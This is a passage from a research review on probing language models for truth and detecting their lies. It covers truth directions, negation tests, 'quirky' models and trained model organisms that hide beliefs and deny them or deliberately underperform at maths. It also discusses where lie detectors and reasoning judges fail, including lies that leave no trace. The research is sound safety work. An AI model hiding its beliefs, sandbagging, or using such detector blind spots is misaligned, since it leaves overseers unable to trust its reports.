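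The descriptions often contain false details about the text, such as the name of a king it never mentioned. Claims about general themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several tokens. A harder problem is that the verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer something from a hidden state that the state doesn't encode. This matters for the most striking result, in which AI agents used the descriptions, without seeing the training data, to find out that a model had been trained to exploit known flaws in its scoring system. The verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so it may have supplied some of the knowledge from its own weights.

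The reconstruction loss also doesn't determine whose belief a description reports. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "the model believes" and "the user believes" in every description, and the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap. The loss would be the same, much as flipping a probe's answers leaves the CCS loss unchanged. The words stay close to their usual meanings because training starts from a set of summaries and penalises drift from that starting point. Another Claude model wrote the summaries after seeing only the text, and had to imagine what a language model reading it would be thinking about.

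## Truth directions tested on negations and new tasks

Unsupervised methods could not reliably specify truth as the feature to find, but labels do, at least for statements that people can check. So in 2023 several groups trained probes on simple labelled statements and tested whether the probes worked on other kinds of statements.

### A classifier for unseen topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took true statements from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. They ran the statements through two models with about 7 billion parameters each and trained a small neural network to predict truth from the hidden states. They trained it on five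 topics at a time and tested it on the sixth.

On Llama 2's best layer, the classifier averaged 83% accuracy, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. On the best layer of the older OPT model, its accuracy was 71%. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%, as did the same classifier on BERT's hidden states.

Azaria and Mitchell expected a model to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, the next sentence may well call this a misconception. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced this effect in a one-layer model. When true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements in its training data, the model first memorised the facts and then learned to separate true from false along a line. But prediction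 rewards a model for tracking what its training text treats as factual, which differs from the truth where the text is wrong.

They also ran a check similar to a control task. With the labels randomly shuffled, the classifier's accuracy on its own training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, and they concluded that it couldn't simply memorise the statements. That conclusion is too strong. The first layer alone has over a million weights for about 5,000 statements, and they trained the classifier for only five passes through the data, so it might have memorised them with longer training. Still, memorising statements wouldn't help it with a new topic. A larger concern is that nearly all the statements had the same form, so any feature that correlated with truth in one topic probably did in the others too.

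### The same classifier on negations

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy dropped, a result they later cited in their work on standards for belief. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

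| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after wider training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Claims about companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated company claims | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated company claims, after wider training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

A classifier that tracked truth would have stayed near 82% accuracy on the negated facts, while one unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18%. The result was in between, so the classifier had probably learned a mixture of features. The wider training still brought accuracy only a little above chance, even though it included the original version of every test statement and negated statements on the other subject.

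Contrast-consistent search (CCS) did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs made of a statement and its negation, and accuracy was between 50% and 57% despite a loss close to zero. In the last layer, the probe's average probability was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so it was detecting the word "not". Subtracting each group's average state is supposed to prevent this. The subtraction gives both groups the same average score under a linear probe, which would have made them much harder to separate, but these figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 units.

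### What a belief would have to be

Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that better training data would solve the problem. A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth they can establish. On such statements, many other properties coincide with truth or nearly do:

- true and free of negation
- true and easy to verify online
- true and commonly believed
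- accepted by the scientific community

A researcher can rule out the first property by adding negations, but ruling out all the properties would require statements that nobody can label with confidence. Consistency tests fail because of the same properties, as Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out several months before Google DeepMind's theorems.

Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Such a probe has been compared to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they aren't his views, since he buys shares based on his original advice. A probe can likewise turn information in a hidden state into correct answers that the model never uses.

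They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A state represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it for its task, and it can be mistaken. Under the last condition, a model that has learned a falsehood should represent it as true, and a probe that reads the model's belief will then disagree with the correct label. If a probe instead gives the correct label for every fact the model has got wrong, that counts against the probe.

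None of this implies that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann disagree with critics who argue that a system trained only to predict words can't keep track of truth. They point out that an investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Whether a model has beliefs is then mostly an empirical question, but a probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to answer it.

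### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to address several of these objections. They wrote simple statements on topics such as cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, and added negated versions of some of them. They also chose which hidden states to probe by testing which ones affected the model's answer. While the model judged "The city of Chicago is in Canada", they replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from a run on the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing states at the city's name or at the end of the prompt changed the answer, as expected. Replacing them at the end of the statement, where the model had just read the whole claim, also changed the answer, and they probed the hidden states there for truth.

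Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. If μ⁺ is the average state of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

which is also the direction that mean projection erases. They centre the states, and p = sigmoid(θ·h) is the probability that a statement is true.

Suppose truth adds (2, 0) to a state and falsehood subtracts it, while a large city adds (1, 1) and a small one subtracts it. (The numbers are invented.)

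| Statement | h | Score with the difference of means, (4, 0) | Score with logistic regression, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, large city | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| True, small city | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| False, large city | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| False, small city | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference between the averages points exactly along the truth direction. Logistic regression again tends towards the direction with the widest margin, which here is (1, −1). Both probes classify all four statements correctly.

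The choice of direction matters when researchers use it to change a state. Adding the difference of means, (4, 0), to the state of the false statement about a large city gives (3, 1), the state of a true statement about a large city. The equivalent step for the logistic probe is (2, −2), which gives (1, −1), the state of a true statement about a small city, so it changes the city's size as well as the statement's truth. The difference of means avoids this only because size is independent of truth in the example. If the two were correlated, it would pick up both, like mean projection.

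### Transfer and intervention

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Probes generally transferred better when the training data also included each statement's opposite, and they transferred better in the larger models.

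To check whether the truth probes had merely learned which text was probable, they also trained probes on non-factual text ending in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some data where the correlation was negative. It is negative for many negated statements because "France" remains a likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in". The truth probes must therefore have learned more than probability.

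The interventions used prompts that asked whether a Spanish translation was true or false. Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured

effect = (d after the change − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements),

where d is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that the change made no difference, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones. They also ran the experiment in reverse, subtracting the direction from true statements.

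| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
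| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means had much larger effects than the other probes, although all of them classified the translations about equally well. The model's answer clearly depends on this direction. It is less clear that the direction represents truth, because the direction found from likely and unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is due to the high correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish translations. Negated translations, where that correlation is −0.89, would have been a better test.

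Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

### Truth and polarity

In the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark saw that the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned later. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such patterns with two directions. One, t_G, separates true from false in general. The other, t_P, also separates them but reverses its sign when the statement is negated. Leaving out the average state and random variation,

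h = τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. For example, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2):

| Statement | τ | p | h | Score with w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
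| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative statements points along (1, 2) and ranks the negated statements backwards, with an AUROC of 0. The second number is positive whenever the sentence mentions Paris and France together, with or without "not". It could therefore represent what Marks and Tegmark call close association. BERT seemed to rely on something similar when it completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

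The example generalises. Affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P, so the affirmative probe's score for a true negated statement is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe transfers to negations if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and gets the negations backwards if t_P is longer. These cases correspond to the aligned, perpendicular and opposite directions that Marks and Tegmark saw. Training on both kinds of statement avoids the problem because the average of the affirmative and negated directions is t_G. Half the difference between them is t_P. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, constructs t_G and t_P in much the same way.

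Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on it distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It was also 95% accurate on scenarios where the model itself produced lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

A commenter on the online summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether t_G was a real feature of the model or a combination of several other features, and whether such a combination might fail on French text, for example. Bürger replied that they couldn't rule this out. The direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different punctuation, but nobody can test every change in the data.

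### Transfer as a standard test

After 2023, researchers judged truth probes mainly by testing them on new kinds of data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected that earlier probes had failed such tests because they had overfit spurious correlations. Probes trained on a single task also transferred poorly in their study, but training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

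Testing a probe on negated statements can expose one that detects how closely a statement's terms are associated rather than whether the statement is true. Such a probe could pass a control task and also beat a randomly initialised network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a random network as a baseline for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for statements about animals had an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained model and 0.50–0.58 on a random copy. The probes therefore relied on something the model had learned, but that could be association as well as truth. Negation can separate the two because closely associated terms tend to make an affirmative statement true and a negated one false.

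But a spurious feature can also transfer. A probe that detects what people commonly believe would work on cities, negations, translations and simple sums, because people are right about all of these. Testing on well-known misconceptions would expose this probe, but not one that detects what experts believe. As with the spuriousness score, researchers can check only for features they already suspect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, still called for training data that separates truth from such features.

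A failed transfer test is also hard to interpret. In the Paris example, the affirmative probe fails on negations even though a general truth direction exists. A change in format can also make a probe fail. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements or short conversations did poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came earlier. Ending every conversation with the same instruction to think about truth and lies improved transfer considerably.

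### Capability and depth

Bao and colleagues argued that Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed probes for a fault in the model. Bao's team trained four types of probe on Llama models of increasing capability, using affirmative statements from six topics, and tested the probes on the negated versions. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negations |
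|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The 0.5 AUROC threshold makes sense as a test of the two-direction account because it is roughly where t_G becomes longer than t_P, though an AUROC just above 0.5 would be useless in practice. In the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference, which supports the claim that the model matters more.

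Bao and colleagues chose one layer for each model, while Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it almost always scored false statements above true ones. The AUROC recovered in the middle layers.

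The lengths of the two directions changed along with this. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

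They present the failure in early layers as matching what Levinstein and Herrmann found. But Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layer and the fourth and eighth from last, where this account predicts transfer should work, so depth can't explain their result. The explanation might instead be the older model, as Bao and colleagues suggest, the more varied statements, or the use of a neural network as the probe. Testing a linear probe on the middle layers of the same model would help decide between these explanations.

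### Transfer between tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven question-answering tasks, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed on dissimilar ones. Probes trained on six tasks also scored substantially lower on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

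Azizian and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between probe directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, because two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional hidden space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A value of 0.4 would therefore indicate that two directions have a lot in common.

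The ordinary cosine can also mislead, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out, because it counts numbers that hardly vary as much as those that vary a great deal. They weight it by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) will give similar answers on nearly every example if the first input has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite, but their similarity weighted by these variances is 91/109, or 0.83. In experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

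Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Some kinds of lying were an exception, but a probe trained on all the datasets did well on those too. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. After removing four general directions, they could still train probes that worked on one kind of truth and were close to chance on the others.

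A jointly trained probe's success is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it seems. Suppose a model's state encodes the truth of mathematical statements only in its first number and the truth of historical statements only in its second. A probe with weights (1, 1) will classify both correctly, even though the two directions are unrelated. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of the separate probes, and took this as evidence that the directions were unrelated. A better test is to leave a whole kind of task out of training and then evaluate the probe on it. The probes in their study mostly failed this test.

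### How the results might fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured.

| Study | What the label means | Where the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | A given statement is true | One layer per model, 7B to 70B | Transfer to negations improves with capability |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answer is correct | Mainly the last layer, 7B | Transfer only between similar tasks |
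| Poulis and colleagues | A given statement is true | Every layer, 2B to 9B | Negations reversed early and correct later; poor transfer to counting |
| Ying and colleagues | A statement is true, or the model is honest | One middle layer, 70B | Good transfer between kinds of truth, poor transfer to some lies |

The meaning of the label probably matters most. If a model gives a wrong answer that it represents as true, a good truth probe should classify the answer as true. But the probes used by Azizian and colleagues had to predict mistakes, so under their labels this would count as an error. A model might make mistakes in biology because it lacks a fact and in mathematics because it miscalculates, so there is no strong reason to expect one direction to detect both.

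Probes can also fail on harder versions of the statements they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. With sums, transfer got worse with each added operation. These failures may be weak evidence about truth directions, because the model may not have computed the answer by the full stop. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could judge the statements correctly, and the harder statements were also longer.

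The prompt can also change the result. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was correct, the direction for simple facts became almost orthogonal to the one found without that question. But transfer from arithmetic to simple facts improved, and for probes trained on sums with two operations it rose from weak to an average AUROC of 0.96.

The evidence fits a fairly general truth direction, read from a capable model's middle or later layers, for simple facts the model already knows. It doesn't support a single direction that works for every task, layer and prompt. The model may also not use the direction that transfers best. When Ying and colleagues shifted hidden states along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction made the model slightly worse.

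### A sentence about its own score

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues on logical grounds that no probe can capture truth completely. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. Jansma gives the probe this sentence to judge:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

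The sentence is false if the probe outputs TRUE and true if the probe outputs FALSE, so the probe is wrong either way. Researchers can write a sentence like this for any probe they can build, because English can describe all of them.

For a particular probe, what Jansma calls a paradox is just a wrong output. Anyone can run the probe, read its output and then work out whether the sentence is true. The argument proves that no fixed probe that always answers true or false can be right about every sentence in a language that can describe the probe.

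As Jansma notes, the proof doesn't depend on the probe being linear. It would apply equally to a neural network of any size or to a panel of experts who had to answer true or false. A person can't correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?" either, but that doesn't mean people can't tell whether Paris is in France. The argument sets no minimum error rate on ordinary statements, because their truth doesn't depend on what the probe outputs.

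Jansma also tested the sentence on a real probe, a logistic classifier on a difference-of-means direction from Qwen3.5-4B. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly. Its scores on self-referential sentences of this kind were erratic, though it classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly. The erratic scores add little to the proof, since either classification would have been wrong. The model also had no information about what a probe built after its training would output.

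Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps in some cases. If "This sentence is not true" has a score of x, it must also have a score of 1 − x, so x = 0.5 is consistent. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because its truth changes abruptly at 0.5. A probe that could decline to answer would avoid the error on Jansma's original sentence, but it would no longer classify every sentence.

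Even the worst-case standard for eliciting latent knowledge doesn't require a probe to classify such sentences correctly, because a model that can't predict the probe's output doesn't know whether Jansma's sentence is true.

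## Models with planted false answers and models playing a role

To test whether a probe reads a model's beliefs, researchers need cases where the model says something it doesn't believe, and they need to know what it does believe. They can't look up a model's beliefs, so they have tried to create cases where the beliefs are known. Some trained models to give particular wrong answers. Others asked models to play characters who are wrong about well-known facts.

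### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". (This Alice is unrelated to the film expert in Google DeepMind's experiments.) They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, and each set had its own kind of mistake. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each set to produce 96 "quirky" models.

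In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

| Sum in the prompt | Alice's label | Bob's label |
|---|---|---|
| 45 + 32 = 77 | True | False |
| 45 + 32 = 87 | False | True |
| 45 + 32 = 79 | False | False |

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The model answers correctly on Alice's prompts, so a probe could fit the training data by tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the correct answer, while probes in later layers were less predictable.

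The hardest test imitated a situation in which people can label only easy questions. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, and measured

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's labels on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the correct labels on Alice's prompts. Both are measured against the correct answers. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them when the difficulty stayed the same and 75% when it changed. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

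CCS recovered 54% in the same test. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%. This is a problem for the method, because an unsupervised probe is supposed to learn from questions that nobody can label.

The probe's task may be easier on the addition set than elsewhere, because a model has to work out the correct sum before it can add one to the first digit, so its hidden states must contain the truth. But this can't explain all the results. In the set on inference between sentences, Bob answers "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never", which requires no inference, and the best method still recovered 86% of the gap.

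Mallen and colleagues also tried the anomaly detection that ARC had proposed. They trained a detector on probe outputs from Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. This test was fairly easy for the detector, since every prompt it had to flag contained a name absent from its training data.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only on contexts where the model is supposed to answer correctly, as with Alice. The problem has the same form as the one with negated statements, with the prescribed answer in place of polarity. A probe fitted only on Alice's prompts mixes a direction for truth with one for the answer the model is supposed to give. When Bob's label is wrong, the two directions shift the probe's output in opposite ways, and the longer one determines the result. If the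 longer one is the direction for the prescribed answer, the probe's AUROC will be close to zero even though the truth is still in the hidden state, so an AUROC below chance doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

The balance between the two directions can also change with depth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the model plays a game with an ally and a rival, and one instruction tells it to give the rival false answers. Probes fitted on the ally's questions recovered the true answer in middle layers and gave the opposite answer only in later ones, which resembles the pattern in the quirky models. The recommended remedy is to include labelled deceptive contexts in the training data, where the true and prescribed answers differ. This works if such examples are available, but they may not be available for the lies that matter most.

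### Checking what a trained model believes

A quirky model gives wrong answers, but it may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still represent the sky as blue, might come to represent it as green, or might learn to produce the word "green" after certain questions without representing anything about the sky. The model is lying only in the first case, so only that case is a fair test for a lie detector.

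In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a known behaviour. They found little evidence that these models held the beliefs that earlier work had assumed. This makes a detector's successes on these models as hard to interpret as its failures. If a detector missed a "lie", it may have been wrong, or there may have been no lie.

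So they trained 13 model organisms of their own, based on two related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One kind of organism secretly believes that the user is female. Others invent academic citations, or deliberately do badly at maths questions in English. They made each organism as follows:

1. Write instructions that describe the hidden behaviour and tell the model to deny it when asked.
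2. Have the base model answer about 2,000 questions under those instructions, mixed with ordinary trivia.
3. Have another model make small edits so that the answers fit the intended behaviour more consistently.
4. Discard answers whose written reasoning shows no clear sign of the belief.
5. Remove the instructions and fine-tune the model on what is left.

The resulting model reasons, in effect, that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, and then replies that it has no such information.

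The models might still have only learned to recite this reasoning, so Cooney and colleagues tested them on new questions where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, when a user asks for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. On such questions, the gender organisms acted on their trained belief 60% of the time with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. A similar male organism from the lie-detection benchmark Liars' Bench did so 49% of the time, and an older female organism treated the user as male 23% of the time. The organisms that underperformed at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

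This kind of test gives much better evidence than a false answer alone. Cooney and colleagues report it only for the gender and maths organisms, so the evidence for the others is weaker.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- **Apollo probe:** a linear probe on the hidden states of the model's answer, trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions.
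- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a probe on the hidden state where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.
- **Reasoning judge:** another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the written reasoning and the answer and rates how likely a lie is.

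In the test for prompted lies, each model was given trivia questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, this time with one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying. The test covered 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

The results on the trained organisms were much worse. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. These are medians:

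| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on trained lies was 0.82.

The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers about three times in four, as measured by AUROC, although it looked useless by balanced accuracy. Part of the drop in balanced accuracy therefore comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers to an unrelated set of requests. A threshold tuned on the new questions would do better, but tuning it would require knowing which answers were lies.

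Fine-tuning does not seem to explain the whole drop. To separate its effect from that of the topic, Cooney and colleagues put the instructions for the gender secret in an ordinary prompt to models that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did poorly even then, so they seem to fail on this type of lie whether or not training produced it. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

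### Why the checking favours the judge

The judge reads the same written reasoning that Cooney and colleagues used to decide which examples to keep. In an invented example, half of a model's lies leave a clear trace in its reasoning, and a judge catches 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. The judge catches 50% of all the lies, but would appear to catch 90% if researchers kept only the lies that leave a trace.

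The filter also affected the model organisms. Cooney and colleagues trained them on reasoning that states the hidden belief, and the organisms then tended to write that belief out. They also didn't tell the organisms to hide anything from a judge, though a model that could control its reasoning might hide things from one.

The problem is circular. To show that a model believes something it denies, researchers need a method for detecting the belief, and any such method is itself a kind of lie detector. A test set can therefore include only lies that some existing method can expose. This excludes lies that leave no trace, which may be the most dangerous.

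Whether a detector needs to read a model's beliefs depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will justify claims such as "we are 95% sure this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal", from a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several. They conclude that current detectors are far from meeting the strong hope. For the weak hope, a detector may not need to read beliefs, since auditors can use a signal that only correlates with misbehaviour to decide where to look.

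### Fifteen characters who are wrong about the facts

Role-play offers another way to separate a model's output from its latent knowledge. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 answers.

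They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They identified this belief by sampling five answers to every question from the assistant. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even if it is following instructions. They chose this definition because a user who reads a falsehood is misinformed whether or not the model was playing a role.

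Most of the probes seemed to work at first, but in this comparison every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a persona's. A probe that detected only the words "You are a staunch flat-earther" would therefore get a perfect score. Experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* show that this risk is real, because probes could tell a deceptive instruction from an honest one even when the response made no claim that could be true or false.

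Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both answers after the same persona prompt, as if the flat-earther had given both. A probe that detects only the prompt would now score 0.5. The table shows AUROCs for Llama and includes two versions of one of the eight earlier probes. The last column comes from a separate test of whether probes confuse truth with following instructions.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Truth against instructions |
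|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, unsupervised | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, supervised | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
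| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two earlier probes that scored well in both comparisons were trained on data in which the prompt did not indicate the label. The supervised probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored below chance, and in its training data the instruction always indicated the label.

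The Did-You-Lie probe's performance fell the most. This may be because the persona prompt still applies when the model answers the follow-up question about whether it lied. A model playing a flat-earther might therefore say it lied after stating that the Earth is round.

### Confounders

Three further tests separated truth from something that often accompanies it. One used a quiz that rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer more likely. Another described a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but didn't require the model to agree. The third put truth in conflict with instructions. For example, it asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this third test, and the exception was a probe that reversed true and false on the persona answers.

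Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that these confounders at least partly explain the failures under a shared persona prompt. The scores give this only limited support. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had one of the worst scores on the instruction test, 0.032, but one of the best under a shared persona prompt, 0.901. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 under the persona prompt. The model may represent obeying a formatting rule differently from staying in character.

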